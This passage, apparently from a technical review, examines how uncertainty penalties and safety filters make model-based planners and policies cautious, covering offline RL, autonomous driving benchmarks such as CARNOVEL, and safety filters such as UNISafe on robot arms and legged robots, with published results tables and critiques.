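Hong, Kumar and Levine (2022), in *Confidence-Conditioned Value Functions for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train for many levels of caution at once. For each action, their network learns lower bounds on the value at every confidence level. In the simplest version, the penalty for an action recorded n times is

α√(ln(1/ξ)/n),

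where ξ is the permitted probability that the bound is too high. During deployment, the agent compares the values at each level with the rewards it receives and favors the levels that fit best. If it keeps earning more than a cautious level predicts, it becomes less cautious.

This method has no world model and doesn't plan, but its results separate the benefit of adjusting caution from the benefit of learning many levels of it. On 17 Atari video games, the agent scored 59.1, 110.1 and 77.8 with three kinds of dataset when it adapted its level of caution, and 56.2, 105.9 and 64.7 when the level was fixed. The 95% confidence intervals overlap for the first two datasets but not for the third. The agent adapts over real episodes, and in a small grid world it became less cautious over ten of them. Hong and colleagues argue that α is easier to tune in their method because the designer doesn't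 have to commit to one level of caution, but someone still has to choose α.

### What each method leaves to choose

| Method | Trials on the real system | What someone still has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical constant | None | An uncertainty estimate that bounds the true error |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | None for λ itself | The evaluator's own settings, which often require trials |
| TOReL | None | The candidate values of λ |
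| Uncertainty budget | None | The budget δ |
| Conformal calibration | None | The allowed rate of false alarms |
| LION | Small steps during operation | When to stop |
| Many confidence levels | Adapts over real episodes | The scale α |

Of the methods that need no trials, only TOReL has direct evidence that it chooses settings that perform well, and that evidence is for trained policies. Conformal calibration is the most practical way to set a limit for an agent that must stay in familiar states. Its one parameter, the share of familiar trajectories that the agent may reject, means the same thing for every robot and uncertainty estimator. If the agent can recover from small mistakes, an operator could start from that limit and relax it gradually. How much reward to give up for more caution depends on how harmful an accident would be. The designer has to specify this because recordings of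 safe behavior don't contain it.

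## Driving tests in unfamiliar road scenes

A robot that prefers familiar states can often take another path, but a car usually has to follow its route. If that route includes a roundabout and the training data contain none, every plan that makes progress is unfamiliar, and the planner can only pick the least unfamiliar one. Driving tests therefore mostly measure whether penalizing uncertainty helps a car get through unfamiliar scenes, rather than whether it helps the car avoid them.

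### How robust imitative planning scores a trajectory

In *Deep Imitative Models for Flexible Inference, Planning, and Control*, Rhinehart, McAllister and Levine (2018) trained a model on 25 hours of simulated driving by a competent driver (the expert). Given sensor readings x, the model assigns a likelihood q(y | x) to any trajectory y, a sequence of the car's future positions. The likelihood is high if the expert would probably drive that way. The planner looks for a trajectory that is likely and ends near the goal.

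Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, noted that a single model of this kind tends to fail in unfamiliar scenes. Their method, robust imitative planning (RIP), trains an ensemble of K models and gives each trajectory the score

A[log q₁(y | x), …, log q_K(y | x)] − ‖y_T − g‖²/(2ε²),

where A is either the average or the minimum, y_T is the last position of the trajectory and g is the goal. The planner improves the trajectory by following the gradient of this score. A simple controller turns the result into steering, throttle and braking, and the car replans as it moves.

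The tolerance ε acts as a penalty weight. Missing the goal by 2 meters lowers a trajectory's score by 2 points if ε is 1 meter, but by only half a point if ε is 2 meters. A larger tolerance therefore makes the planner give up more progress for a trajectory the expert would be more likely to drive.

RIP's models predict what an expert driver would do. RIP doesn't predict how the car will respond to the road or how other drivers will react to the car. If the sensors can't detect a patch of ice, an ordinary turn gets a high score even though the car would slide. RIP uses the same aggregation rules as the planners described so far, but applies them to a different kind of prediction.

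It also mixes familiarity with disagreement. Suppose three models score three ways through a roundabout, all ending equally close to the goal.

| Trajectory | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the circle | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Cut across the island | −2 | −2 | −8 | −4 | −8 |
| Go around the wrong way | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 |

The worst-case rule selects the path around the circle, while averaging selects the one across the island. Under the worst-case rule, the second and third trajectories both score −8, although the models' predictions differ for one and all give the other a very low probability of being driven by the expert. A low score can therefore reflect either disagreement between the models or an unusual maneuver. Both are reasons for caution when the goal is to keep a car close to recorded behavior.

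Averaging is also more cautious in RIP than in PETS, because RIP averages log-likelihoods, so a single very low likelihood can make the planner reject a trajectory. If model 3 gave the shortcut −12 instead of −8, the shortcut's average would fall to about −5.3 and the planner would follow the circle. If the planner averaged the likelihoods themselves, the shortcut would still score about 13 times higher than the circle.

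### Results on CARNOVEL

Filos and colleagues built a benchmark called CARNOVEL in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Every method learned from a rule-based autopilot driving in one simulated town. The tests put the car in scenes missing from that town, such as hills, roundabouts and turns that aren't right angles. They also included a busy town. A run succeeded if the car reached its destination without a collision or traffic violation. The table gives success rates in percent with the published standard errors.

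| Planner | Abnormal turns (70 runs) | Busy town (110 runs) | Hills (40 runs) | Roundabouts (50 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single imitative model | 74.3 ± 11.3 | 47.1 ± 14.5 | 70.0 ± 10.5 | 20.0 ± 9.4 |
| Ensemble, highest score | 68.6 ± 9.0 | 50.9 ± 20.6 | 75.0 ± 0.0 | 6.0 ± 9.7 |
| Ensemble, average score | 84.3 ± 14.2 | 64.5 ± 23.3 | 97.5 ± 7.9 | 38.0 ± 6.3 |
| Ensemble, lowest score | 87.1 ± 14.2 | 62.7 ± 5.2 | 87.5 ± 13.2 | 42.0 ± 6.3 |

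The planner in the second row serves as a control. It also used an ensemble, but it rated each trajectory by the highest score any model gave it, and it did no better overall than a single model. So the gain came from combining the scores cautiously, not just from training more networks.

The size of the gain is less certain. On abnormal turns, the worst-case rule led the single model by 12.9 points, which is less than its standard error. The 70 runs covered only seven start-destination pairs, with ten runs each, and the hills had only four pairs. Runs on the same road tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less information than the same number of runs on different roads.

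Averaging did better than the worst-case rule on hills, with 39 successful runs compared with 35. Even if all the runs were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in five. It may still be real, because the worst-case rule scores each trajectory by its lowest score from any model, so one badly trained model can cause a good trajectory to be rejected. Filos and colleagues mention this risk and suggest CVaR as a milder alternative. Averaging more clearly outperformed the single model on hills (39 successes compared with 28, p of about 0.0015 by the same calculation).

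Infraction rates are too noisy to rank the planners in most scenes. On abnormal turns, the single model had 5.6 ± 4.1 infractions per kilometer, the average rule 7.9 ± 5.7 and the worst-case rule 4.9 ± 3.6. The average rule completed more runs than the single model but may have had more infractions per kilometer. Hills were the exception, with 6.9 ± 4.1 infractions per kilometer for the single model and 0.3 ± 0.5 for the average rule.

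Even the best version of RIP failed on 58% of roundabout runs. Filos and colleagues report that single imitative models complete almost every route in an ordinary CARLA test in a second town, so RIP's cautious planning recovered only part of the performance lost on unfamiliar roads.

Another experiment shows a drawback of staying too close to recorded driving. Filos and colleagues replaced the gradient search with a choice among 64 typical trajectories from the autopilot's data. Planning became 20 times faster and worked equally well in familiar scenes, but the fixed set was useless in unfamiliar ones. For example, if the recorded data contains only right-angle turns, it may have no trajectory that fits a roundabout.

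Filos and colleagues also tested the method on nuScenes, a set of real recordings from Boston and Singapore. In Boston, the worst-case planner's trajectories were on average 3.29 meters from the human driver's path, compared with 3.64 meters for the single model. The planner didn't control a car in this test, and the researchers couldn't ensure that the scenes were unfamiliar.

A later planner without an ensemble did better on roundabouts. *Distribution-aware Goal Prediction and Conformant Model-based Planning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (Francis, Chen and colleagues, 2022) predicts several possible goals for the next few seconds, describes them relative to the road's centerline, and uses MPC with a simple model of a car's motion to reach them. The planner succeeded in 80% of roundabout runs, 100% of hill runs, 76% of busy-town runs and 83% of abnormal turns. This isn't a controlled test,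 because the planner used a camera while RIP used lidar, and the RIP results in the comparison match the 2020 figures. But it suggests a different remedy, which is to describe the road in a way that makes a scene less unfamiliar. For example, a roundabout is just another curve when measured from its own centerline. In the busy town, however, this planner committed 5.5 infractions per kilometer, compared with 3.2 for worst-case RIP.

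### Uncertainty four seconds before a crash

For both RIP and the single model, Filos and colleagues collected 50 scenes that led to a crash and recorded the planner's uncertainty four seconds before impact. They found that RIP's uncertainty, measured as the variance of log q(y | x) across the ensemble, was a useful warning of a crash, but the single model's, measured as the negative log-likelihood of its plan, was not.

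This seems to conflict with Wang's navigation study, where disagreement was almost unrelated to the distance to an obstacle. The results probably differ because the accidents had different causes. Wang's robot hit obstacles of a kind it had often met, whereas the cars in CARNOVEL crashed on roads unlike any in their data. Disagreement can warn of crashes caused by unfamiliar roads even if it doesn't help predict collisions with familiar obstacles.

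A practical alarm also needs a low false-alarm rate. A car that always reported high uncertainty would have warned before all 50 crashes, but everyone would ignore it. The uncertainty formula is another reason for caution, because Lu and colleagues found that a similar variance of log-likelihoods tracked the errors of dynamics models poorly.

RIP's 50 crashes happened even though it was planning cautiously. The planner always executes the trajectory with the best score, however bad that score is. To avoid this, it needs an absolute limit on uncertainty and a fallback for when every trajectory exceeds it. Filos and colleagues add both in a variant called AdaRIP, which hands control to a human driver when the variance passes a threshold and then trains on the driver's actions. In their tests, CARLA's autopilot stood in for the human driver, and success on the hardest scenes rose with the number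 of demonstrations. They acknowledge that AdaRIP learns slowly and can forget earlier learning.

### A penalty trained on highway traffic

The most striking gain from an uncertainty penalty in driving comes from a policy trained in advance. In *Model-Predictive Policy Learning with Uncertainty Regularization for Driving in Dense Traffic*, Henaff, Canziani and LeCun (2019) used 45 minutes of traffic-camera recordings from a stretch of Interstate 80, containing 5,596 car trajectories. They trained a world model to predict a small overhead image of the traffic around a car, and the car's position and velocity, after each change in acceleration and steering.

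They then trained a policy inside this model to minimize

Σₜ [C(sₜ) + λU(sₜ)],

where C penalizes driving close to other cars or over lane markings. U is the variance of the model's predictions under dropout, added up over all the predicted quantities. The penalty acts only during this training, so despite the words "model-predictive" in the title, the results are indirect evidence about planning.

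In the evaluation, one car followed the policy while the others repeated their recorded movements. A run succeeded if the policy's car reached the end of the road segment without hitting another car or leaving the road.

| Controller | Success | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic model, no penalty | 0.0% | 11.9 |
| Constant speed and direction | 16.2% | 87.3 |
| Deterministic model, expert trajectories as target | 63.7% | 157.4 |
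| Deterministic model, uncertainty penalty | 69.1% | 162.4 |
| Best stochastic model, uncertainty penalty | 74.8% | 171.2 |
| Recorded human drivers | 100.0% | 209.4 |

The first and fourth rows differ only in the penalty, so comparing them isolates its effect. Without the penalty, training produced a policy that did worse than leaving the controls alone. The predicted costs show that this policy had exploited the model. In a related comparison, the policy without a penalty had a predicted cost of 0.05 and an uncertainty of 1,081, compared with 0.13 and 0.4 for the policy with a penalty.

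The penalty reduced the uncertainty by a factor of about 2,700. But this is the same uncertainty that training minimized, and it was calculated on states that the model itself predicted. Measuring how close the car stayed to recorded states on the simulated highway would give stronger evidence that the penalty kept it in familiar states.

Much of the benefit seems to have come from staying close to competent driving. The policy in the third row had no uncertainty penalty and was rewarded in training for reproducing the human trajectories over many steps, yet it came within about 5 points of the penalized policy. The two methods could differ much more if the recordings came from poor drivers.

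Two features of the test limit what it shows about unfamiliar scenes. The test trajectories came from the same road and the same 45 minutes as the training data, so the road was familiar. The surrounding cars were recorded, so they couldn't react to the car being tested. Henaff and colleagues think this makes the task harder, because real drivers would try to avoid a collision. It also means that a cautious policy risks being hit from behind if it brakes hard.

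### Driving planners since 2025

Several recent planners measure uncertainty while the car is driving, but mostly in something other than a world model:

- **Candidate trajectories.** Wintel, Høeg and colleagues (2025), in *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, generate 128 candidate trajectories from a single set of camera and lidar readings. A simple safety rule based on them raised the driving score in a CARLA benchmark by 1.7%.
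- **Perception.** *SUPER-AD* (2025) maps where the car can drive, accounts for uncertainty in that map, and scores each trajectory by the least safe point along it. This is the worst-step rule applied to what the car sees now, not to what a model predicts will happen.
- **Interpretation.** *DriveMind* (2026) keeps several rival interpretations of a scene and measures how evenly its belief is spread among them. The measure is high when, for example, a cyclist near a crosswalk might or might not cross. That can happen at an intersection the system has seen a thousand times, so it isn't a sign of unfamiliarity.

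Wintel and colleagues' planner comes closest of these to penalizing a plan's uncertainty, and its gain is small. Few planners copy RIP, perhaps partly because of the resources it needs. *Mimir* (2025) objects that judging driving plans with an ensemble requires several trained models, which significantly increases the resources needed for deployment. *Centaur* (2025) instead retrains the planner during deployment to reduce its uncertainty about which of five directions to take. This makes the planner more decisive, but it can still choose the wrong direction.

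Disagreement between world models is used more often in training. In *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) train a driving policy in CARLA with an ensemble of five small networks that predict the next observation in compressed form. They reward the policy for disagreement among the networks, which sends the car toward unfamiliar situations to collect data, but they also use disagreement to remove unreliable rollouts from training. A predicted state counts as risky if its disagreement is more than two standard deviations above the average for that step, and they discard a rollout if at least a quarter of its states are risky. Comparing each state with the average for its step avoids rejecting long rollouts merely because uncertainty grows with time.

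After 100,000 training steps on a highway task, the results were mixed.

| Method | Reward | Distance (m) | Crash intensity | Average braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, the starting point | 375 | 391 | 2,449 | 1.29% |
| With the bonus and the filter | 476 | 502 | 3,064 | 0.42% |

The car drove 28% farther, but its crash intensity rose by 25%. If crash intensity adds up over an episode, it was about the same per meter driven for both methods. Liu, Peng and colleagues interpret the reduced braking as a sign of stable and efficient control, though in traffic it could also mean the car slowed down too rarely. The bonus and the filter each improved on DreamerV3 on their own. The policy doesn't use disagreement after training, and the test didn't include unfamiliar roads, so these results provide little evidence about caution during planning.

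Other training methods are closer to MOPO and MOReL. *Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with a Physics-Informed World Model* (2026) trains controllers for automated cars in mixed traffic. It subtracts ensemble uncertainty from the predicted reward and ends a rollout when the uncertainty reaches a limit. *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses uncertainty to set the length of each rollout. *InDRiVE* (2025) instead rewards ensemble disagreement, so that its agent explores CARLA before learning a specific task.

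### What driving world models leave out

Driving data can give every model in an ensemble the same error. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) points out that recorded drives almost always end safely, even when they contain a dangerous moment. The study gave two existing world models dashcam images taken up to two seconds before real collisions, and they often predicted that nothing would happen. An ensemble of models trained on such drives could easily agree on a safe ending.

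The study's remedy was to train a world model on 6,194 clips of crashes along with ordinary driving. The model predicts what would follow each candidate trajectory, and a reward function with a heavy collision penalty scores the predicted outcomes to select a trajectory. In 200 difficult scenes where only one of two candidates was good, this method picked the better one more reliably than an existing world model did. The explicit collision penalty is essential because training makes crashes familiar to the model, so a penalty on uncertainty alone might not steer the agent away from them.

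Driving world models also underestimate how much the future can vary. *DriveOddsBench* (Liu, Wu et al., 2026) gave eleven video models the start of 200 real recordings and had each model generate 16 possible futures per recording. It then measured quantities such as the gap to the car ahead. If a model's probabilities were right, the real value would be equally likely to take any of the 17 places when ranked with the 16 samples, so it would fall outside their range in 2/17 of cases, or 11.8%. The real value fell outside the range in 28% of cases for the best model and 61% for the worst. In one example, the car ahead braked in reality but in none of the 16 predictions.

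A planner that judged risk by the spread of such samples would often be overconfident. Multiplying the spread by a constant wouldn't be enough to fix this, because several of the models were also significantly biased in one direction. Liu, Wu and colleagues tested the spread within each model, not the disagreement between models trained on the same data, so their result doesn't show how well an ensemble penalty would work.

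A world model's predictions can even lose information about an obstacle that the car has already seen. Kwon, Delavari and Nam (2026), in *The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap*, trained a small network to detect obstacles from a world model's latent state. On states updated with camera images, the network ranked a state with an obstacle above a state without one 85% of the time. After 15 predicted steps without new images, this fell to 71%. The planner avoided all 28 obstacles when the simulator supplied their exact positions. These results come from a single trained model.

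The developers of all these research systems tested them in simulators, on recordings or in controlled trials. In *Multistep Belief Space Dynamics Learning For Risk-Aware Control*, Gibson, Vlahov and colleagues (2026) planned with learned uncertainty on a full-sized vehicle, but off-road. The published studies therefore do not show whether any car in service on public roads penalizes model uncertainty as it plans, and a company could use such a penalty without disclosing it.

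### When neither stopping nor avoiding is safe

Many robots can respond to high uncertainty by standing still, but a car that stops on a highway can cause an accident. Suppose a car stops in its lane just beyond a bend, and the next driver approaches at 108 kilometers per hour. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and firm braking at 7 meters per second squared, that driver needs about 109 meters to stop. If the bend hides the stationary car until the driver is 80 meters away, the driver can't stop in time.

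A familiarity penalty doesn't reliably prevent a car from stopping where it is dangerous, such as in a fast lane. Recordings from city streets contain thousands of stops at traffic lights, so a planner that scores only the action will treat stopping as familiar everywhere. Scoring the state and action together would help, because few recordings show a car stopping in a fast lane. But then stopping and continuing may both be unfamiliar, and the planner has to compare their consequences.

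Existing tests barely examine this choice. In CARNOVEL's success rate, a car that stops for good before reaching its destination counts the same as one that crashes. A useful test would count the two separately and include drivers behind the car who react realistically.

A soft penalty can also have no effect in an unfamiliar scene. Suppose heavy snow raises the uncertainty of every available plan by 3 units. With a penalty weight of λ, every score drops by 3λ and the ranking stays the same, so the car drives as it would have without the snow. The car slows down only if the models are more certain about slower plans or the designer adds a rule that depends on the total uncertainty. A hard limit on uncertainty might instead reject every plan.

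Avoiding an unfamiliar scene requires a much earlier decision. Filos and colleagues extracted typical trajectories that last four seconds, and the goals come from a separate navigation system that doesn't account for uncertainty. By the time a roundabout falls within the planning horizon, the car is already at its entrance. A navigation system could choose a route with more recorded driving, but it can't predict a fallen tree or a new construction site. In Kwon and colleagues' lane-keeping test, the planner penalized deviations from the lane's center and direction, but the car's runs ended at a curve on its route that was sharper than any in its training data and that it had no familiar way around.

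The remaining options depend on how much time the car has. Slowing from 108 to 54 kilometers per hour cuts its stopping distance from about 109 to 39 meters, but it also increases the speed difference with the traffic behind. Handing control to a person takes a few seconds and requires someone who is paying attention. Pulling over works if there is a shoulder and the car can still reach it. A planner could keep this last option open by using terminal sets like those in SafeMPC. It would accept a plan only if the car could still reach a safe stopping place from the plan's final state. It would have to check this while its predictions of the way to the shoulder were still reliable.

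## Trials on robot arms, legged robots and vehicles

A car on a highway has few good responses to uncertainty, but most laboratory robots can slow down, back away or stop. Trials on these robots are therefore a better test of whether caution prevents failures. But the trials are small, and some of the most informative comparisons still come from simulators.

### Slowing down where a collision is possible

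Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, put an uncertainty penalty into a planner on real robots three years before MOPO. A drone and a remote-controlled car had to learn to avoid obstacles using a single camera, and the penalty was meant to keep their crashes gentle while they learned. An ensemble of networks received an image and a sequence of commands. Each network predicted a number f, which was higher if a collision was more likely. The planner then computed

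P = L(f̄ + λS), with L(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ),

where f̄ and S are the average and standard deviation of the predictions, and L converts any number into a probability. The collision cost was proportional to P times the square of the robot's speed.

If f̄ is −2 and S is 1.5, P is 12% without the penalty and 73% with λ = 2. For a given P, halving the speed cuts the cost to a quarter, which strongly favors slowing down where the networks disagree. Because this penalty applies to disagreement about collisions rather than about the next state, it may avoid the problem in Wang's navigation test, where the models disagreed most in open areas.

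Any penalty that discourages speed could make crashes gentler, so Kahn and colleagues also tried replacing S with a constant in a simulator. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 slowed the drone without making it safer, while a constant of 100 made it safer but much slower. The uncertainty penalty gave a better trade-off between speed and safety, which suggests that it slowed the drone in the right places.

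On the real drone, a penalty with λ = 2 led to substantially fewer crashes, especially fast ones, but the drone took longer to approach its target speed of 1.6 meters per second. Kahn and colleagues suggest that the planner may have converged on a poor strategy because it did not explore better ones, or that the networks may have overestimated their uncertainty. With the penalty, the car had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 meters per second and drove at a similar speed. The difference in crashes could be due to chance, since there were only two experiments per setting. Both robots used five networks, compared with 50 in the simulator, because they had to plan in real time.

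### Seeking uncertainty while learning and avoiding it in use

The vehicle planner of Kim and colleagues reverses its attitude to uncertainty between training and use. Its main test platform is a simulated Land Rover. During training, the planner subtracts 100 times the Jensen-Rényi divergence from the cost of each step, so it prefers maneuvers on which its five networks disagree. In use, it minimizes

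task cost + w₁U + w₂[U > ξ],

where U is the variance of sampled predictions and the bracket equals 1 when U exceeds the threshold ξ and 0 otherwise. The w₁ term is a soft penalty. The w₂ term adds a large fixed cost, equal to that of hitting the edge of the track.

The exploration method affected how well the vehicle drove later. When the planner looked only one step ahead for uncertainty, its model was never good enough to complete a lap of a race track. When the planner sought total uncertainty, including noise, driving improved at first but got worse after 100 rounds of training. Kim and colleagues suspect that this planner kept recording ordinary driving, where noise was high but little was left to learn. The version that sought only disagreement kept improving.

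They then tested the penalties on rough ground at a target speed of 30 kilometers per hour, with a map of the ground's height as an added input to the networks. The recorded driving was on flat ground, and the height maps used in training were random numbers. The training data therefore had no examples of how bumps affect a vehicle, so large bumps were unfamiliar to the networks, which had not learned that such bumps are dangerous.

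| Planner | w₁ | w₂ | ξ | Average roll rate (rad/s) | Peak roll rate (rad/s) | Peak roll acceleration (rad/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0 | 0 | – | 0.28 | 2.46 | 30.7 |
| Soft penalty | 1,000 | 0 | – | 0.33 | 2.06 | 34.0 |
| Soft and hard costs | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 1.56 | 18.4 |
| Hard cost, strict threshold | 0 | 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 1.60 | 22.2 |

Without a penalty, the vehicle drove over high bumps and overturned. The soft penalty steered it around some of them but not the largest, and did not reduce its average roll. With both the soft penalty and the hard cost, the vehicle slowed down before the largest bump and took a detour. The hard cost is still finite, so the planner will cross an uncertain patch if every alternative has a higher total cost. Even with the strict threshold, the vehicle drove over one bump it couldn't avoid.

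Kim and colleagues don't report lap times for this test or how often the vehicle entered uncertain states, so we can't tell how much the penalty slowed the vehicle or how much it helped keep the vehicle in familiar states. They also ran the planner on real off-road vehicles but published no measurements from those trials.

### UNISafe's limit on uncertainty

UNISafe, the filter of Seo and colleagues, doesn't plan the task. It checks each action that a controller or a person proposes:

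1. An encoder turns the camera images into a latent state z, and a world model predicts the next latent state z′.
2. A separate ensemble of small networks also predicts z′. The Jensen-Rényi divergence between their predictions is the uncertainty u.
3. If u exceeds a limit ε, or if the robot might be unable to avoid trouble from z′, the filter substitutes an action from a fallback policy.
4. If the fallback action exceeds the limit too, the robot stops and waits for a person.

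Seo and colleagues use a separate ensemble of small networks because a world model learns its latent states and its predictions together, which makes several copies slow and unstable to train. An ensemble inside the world model was also slightly less accurate in their car test. However, the small networks may make similar predictions where the world model is wrong.

To decide whether trouble is avoidable, the filter uses a safety value,

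V(z) = min{m, max over a of V(z′)}, with m = min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)}.

Here ℓ(z) comes from a classifier trained on labeled failures and is negative in states such as a collapsed tower. The second term of m is negative when uncertainty exceeds the limit, and κ is a scaling constant. V is the lowest margin the robot will reach even if it chooses its later actions as well as possible. For example, the margin might be 0.6 before an arm pushes a block, but fall to −0.2 after the push even if the arm then takes the best available actions. V is then −0.2, and the filter acts before the push.

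V doesn't depend on reward, so a high predicted reward can't outweigh the limit as it can a soft penalty. For the same reason, the filter can work with any controller. But the fallback policy is designed for safety rather than the task, so caution can leave the task unfinished.

The designer has to choose ε instead of λ. Seo and colleagues set ε by conformal calibration. They learn V by trial and error inside the world model, so the filter lacks the formal guarantees of control-theoretic methods. They also assume the robot starts in a familiar, safe state.

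### Signals and thresholds on a simulated car

Seo and colleagues compared uncertainty signals on a simulated car whose safe states they could compute exactly. The 1,000 training drives never entered the forbidden area, so the filter could detect it only by its unfamiliarity. The last column gives the share of drives from safe starting points that stayed safe under the fallback policy.

| Signal | Unsafe states accepted | Safe states rejected | Safe drives |
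|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen-Rényi divergence, calibrated limit | 4.9% | 6.9% | 96.7% |
| Same signal, limit raised by 0.3 | 56.1% | 1.3% | Not reported |
| Same signal, limit lowered by 0.3 | 3.3% | 14.8% | Not reported |
| Variance of the average predictions | 2.8% | 11.2% | 93.8% |
| Largest predicted spread (MOPO) | 11.9% | 21.5% | 79.0% |
| Density of state and action | 12.3% | 1.9% | 76.9% |
| Density of state alone | 43.8% | 0.7% | 64.0% |

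When Seo and colleagues raised the limit, balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe states) fell from 0.94 to 0.71. Lowering the limit reduced it only to 0.91, so a slightly too strict limit did much less harm in this test than a slightly too loose one. The choice between the first and fourth signals mattered less, perhaps because this car's motion contains little noise.

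In another version, the car had to avoid a round obstacle, and the data included some crashes. With 50 random drives added to 1,000 expert ones, balanced accuracy was 0.93 for the filter with the uncertainty limit and 0.84 for one trained only on known hazards. With 500 or more random drives, both filters reached 0.97, so the limit helped most when the data contained few failures. The researchers used the car's true position to switch off the uncertainty limit outside the mapped area, which gave the filter some help.

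### Pulling blocks from a stack

In the next test, a simulated robot arm had to pull out the middle block from a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. Seo and colleagues trained the world model on 3,000 recordings of a controller that had already learned the task, and ran 1,000 trials with each filter.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden | Model loss |
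|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% | 59.3 |
| Known hazards only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% | 60.2 |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% | 43.1 |
| UNISafe with variance of averages | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% | 39.1 |
| UNISafe with largest predicted spread | 64% | 25% | 11% | 39% | 41.4 |
| UNISafe with density | 66% | 24% | 10% | 28% | 41.4 |

UNISafe prevented about 10 more failures per 100 trials than the filter for known hazards. The arm completed the task in about four of those cases and left it unfinished in the rest. With 1,000 trials per filter, the drop in failures is far too large to be chance, but UNISafe overrode more than a third of the arm's actions to achieve it.

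The last column measures familiarity, which is rarely done. Model loss is the world model's training error on the states the arm visited, and it tends to be higher in unfamiliar states. UNISafe reduced both failures and model loss, while the filter for known hazards reduced only failures. This suggests that the uncertainty limit kept the arm closer to its training data. The evidence is indirect because some familiar contacts are hard to predict, and an arm may also lower its average loss by hesitating in an ordinary pose.

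When the filter used the variance of the averages as its signal, the fewest trials failed, but 28% ended unfinished and the success rate was lower than with no filter. Seo and colleagues attribute this to the signal not separating noise from lack of knowledge. That is plausible but uncertain, because Plan2Explore uses the same signal and noise affects it little once data are plentiful. The data may have been too sparse for that, or the calibrated limit may have been stricter in practice.

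UNISafe also reduced failures with other controllers and blocks. With a controller that imitates 200 safe demonstrations, failures fell from 44% to 15%, but unfinished trials rose from 4% to 28%. The filter for known hazards raised this controller's failures to 51%. When the researchers changed the blocks' size, weight and friction, UNISafe reduced the original controller's failures from 52% to 22%.

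Another comparison by Seo and colleagues is relevant to choosing between a soft penalty and a hard limit. They trained a policy on the same recordings, subtracting half the ensemble's disagreement from each reward. The policy failed in 63% of trials. Adding UNISafe reduced failures to 26%, with 33% of trials unfinished. But the penalty applied only during training, and they reported results for only one penalty weight, so the comparison does not show whether a well-tuned penalty in a planner would also be unsafe.

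### Jenga on a real arm

Seo and colleagues tested the filter on a Franka robot arm that had to pull a block from a Jenga tower and place it on top. The model learned from 720 recordings, 90 of which ended in failure. With the filter on, a person controlling the arm remotely could still tilt a block and work it loose. When the person made erratic movements, the filter corrected them.

The researchers then replayed the commands from 50 attempts that had knocked the tower over. The tower fell in 8% of the replays with UNISafe and 82% with the filter for known hazards. UNISafe overrode 19% of the commands. The other filter overrode 8%, even though the researchers had raised its safety threshold to make it intervene more.

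These replays measure prevention but not task completion. Recorded commands don't respond to the scene, so once the filter has moved the arm, the rest of the sequence may no longer make sense. The average model loss was lower with UNISafe (28.5 compared with 33.3), but the values varied widely between replays, so this is weak evidence that the arm stayed in more familiar states. The tower also started in nearly the same arrangement every time.

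The stopping rule worked as intended in a few demonstrations, letting the arm continue when the target block had a new color that the model could handle and stopping it when the image changed drastically. Computing the latent state and its uncertainty took less than 0.1 seconds on a desktop computer.

### When the ensemble agrees on the wrong motion

UNISafe does not detect when a familiar action has an unfamiliar result. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) tested a case like the earlier icy-track example, using a simulated car that moves 1.5 times as fast as expected in a slippery zone. None of the 1,500 training drives included the zone. The ensemble's disagreement stayed low everywhere, and the car hit an obstacle with UNISafe switched on.

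Cao and Bansal's own filter compares each predicted latent state with the one inferred from the next camera image. It uses recent errors to draw a region around the next prediction, then acts on the lowest safety value in that region. In the slippery zone, the errors grew, the region expanded, and the fallback policy steered the car away in time. The filter can respond only after prediction errors appear, so the car needs enough room to recover. Disagreement among models can give an earlier warning when it reflects a gap in their training data, so the two signals are useful together.

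The encoder can also hide a danger, as in the glass door example. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that if a safe and an unsafe state share a latent state, a filter must treat them alike, whatever the value of ε. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) keeps UNISafe's uncertainty limit but also trains the filter against plausible disturbances to the predicted next state. This addresses a gap that Seo and colleagues acknowledge, which is that their safety value covers the expected outcome but ignores unlucky ones.

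### A training penalty on legged robots

The trials on walking robots are indirect evidence, because the uncertainty penalty applies only during training. In *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work*, Li, Krause and Hutter trained policies for the four-legged ANYmal D and the humanoid Unitree G1. They trained the policies on 100-step rollouts imagined by a world model and subtracted λ times the ensemble's variance from each reward.

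The penalty weight had the same visible effect on hardware as in simulation. With λ = 0.2, the robots had unstable gaits, collided with things or failed to walk. With λ = 1, they walked steadily. With λ = 2, they stood still or made small, useless movements. These are descriptions of behavior without counts of falls, so they show that the weight matters but not how many accidents a good weight prevents.

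Li, Krause and Hutter's numerical results compare mixes of training data. They trained ANYmal policies on a million recorded steps, varying the proportions of real and simulated experience, then scored them on the real robot.

| Simulated steps | Real steps | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.82 |
| 800,000 | 200,000 | 0.91 |
| 600,000 | 400,000 | 0.78 |
| 400,000 | 600,000 | 0.59 |

The policy that had collected the data scored 0.79, and one trained by ordinary practice in a simulator scored 0.88. Some real data helped, but too much lowered the score and made failures more common. The researchers attribute this to a lack of risky events, such as falls, in the real recordings. A penalty can discourage a policy from entering those situations, but it can't replace the missing data on how they develop or how to recover from them.

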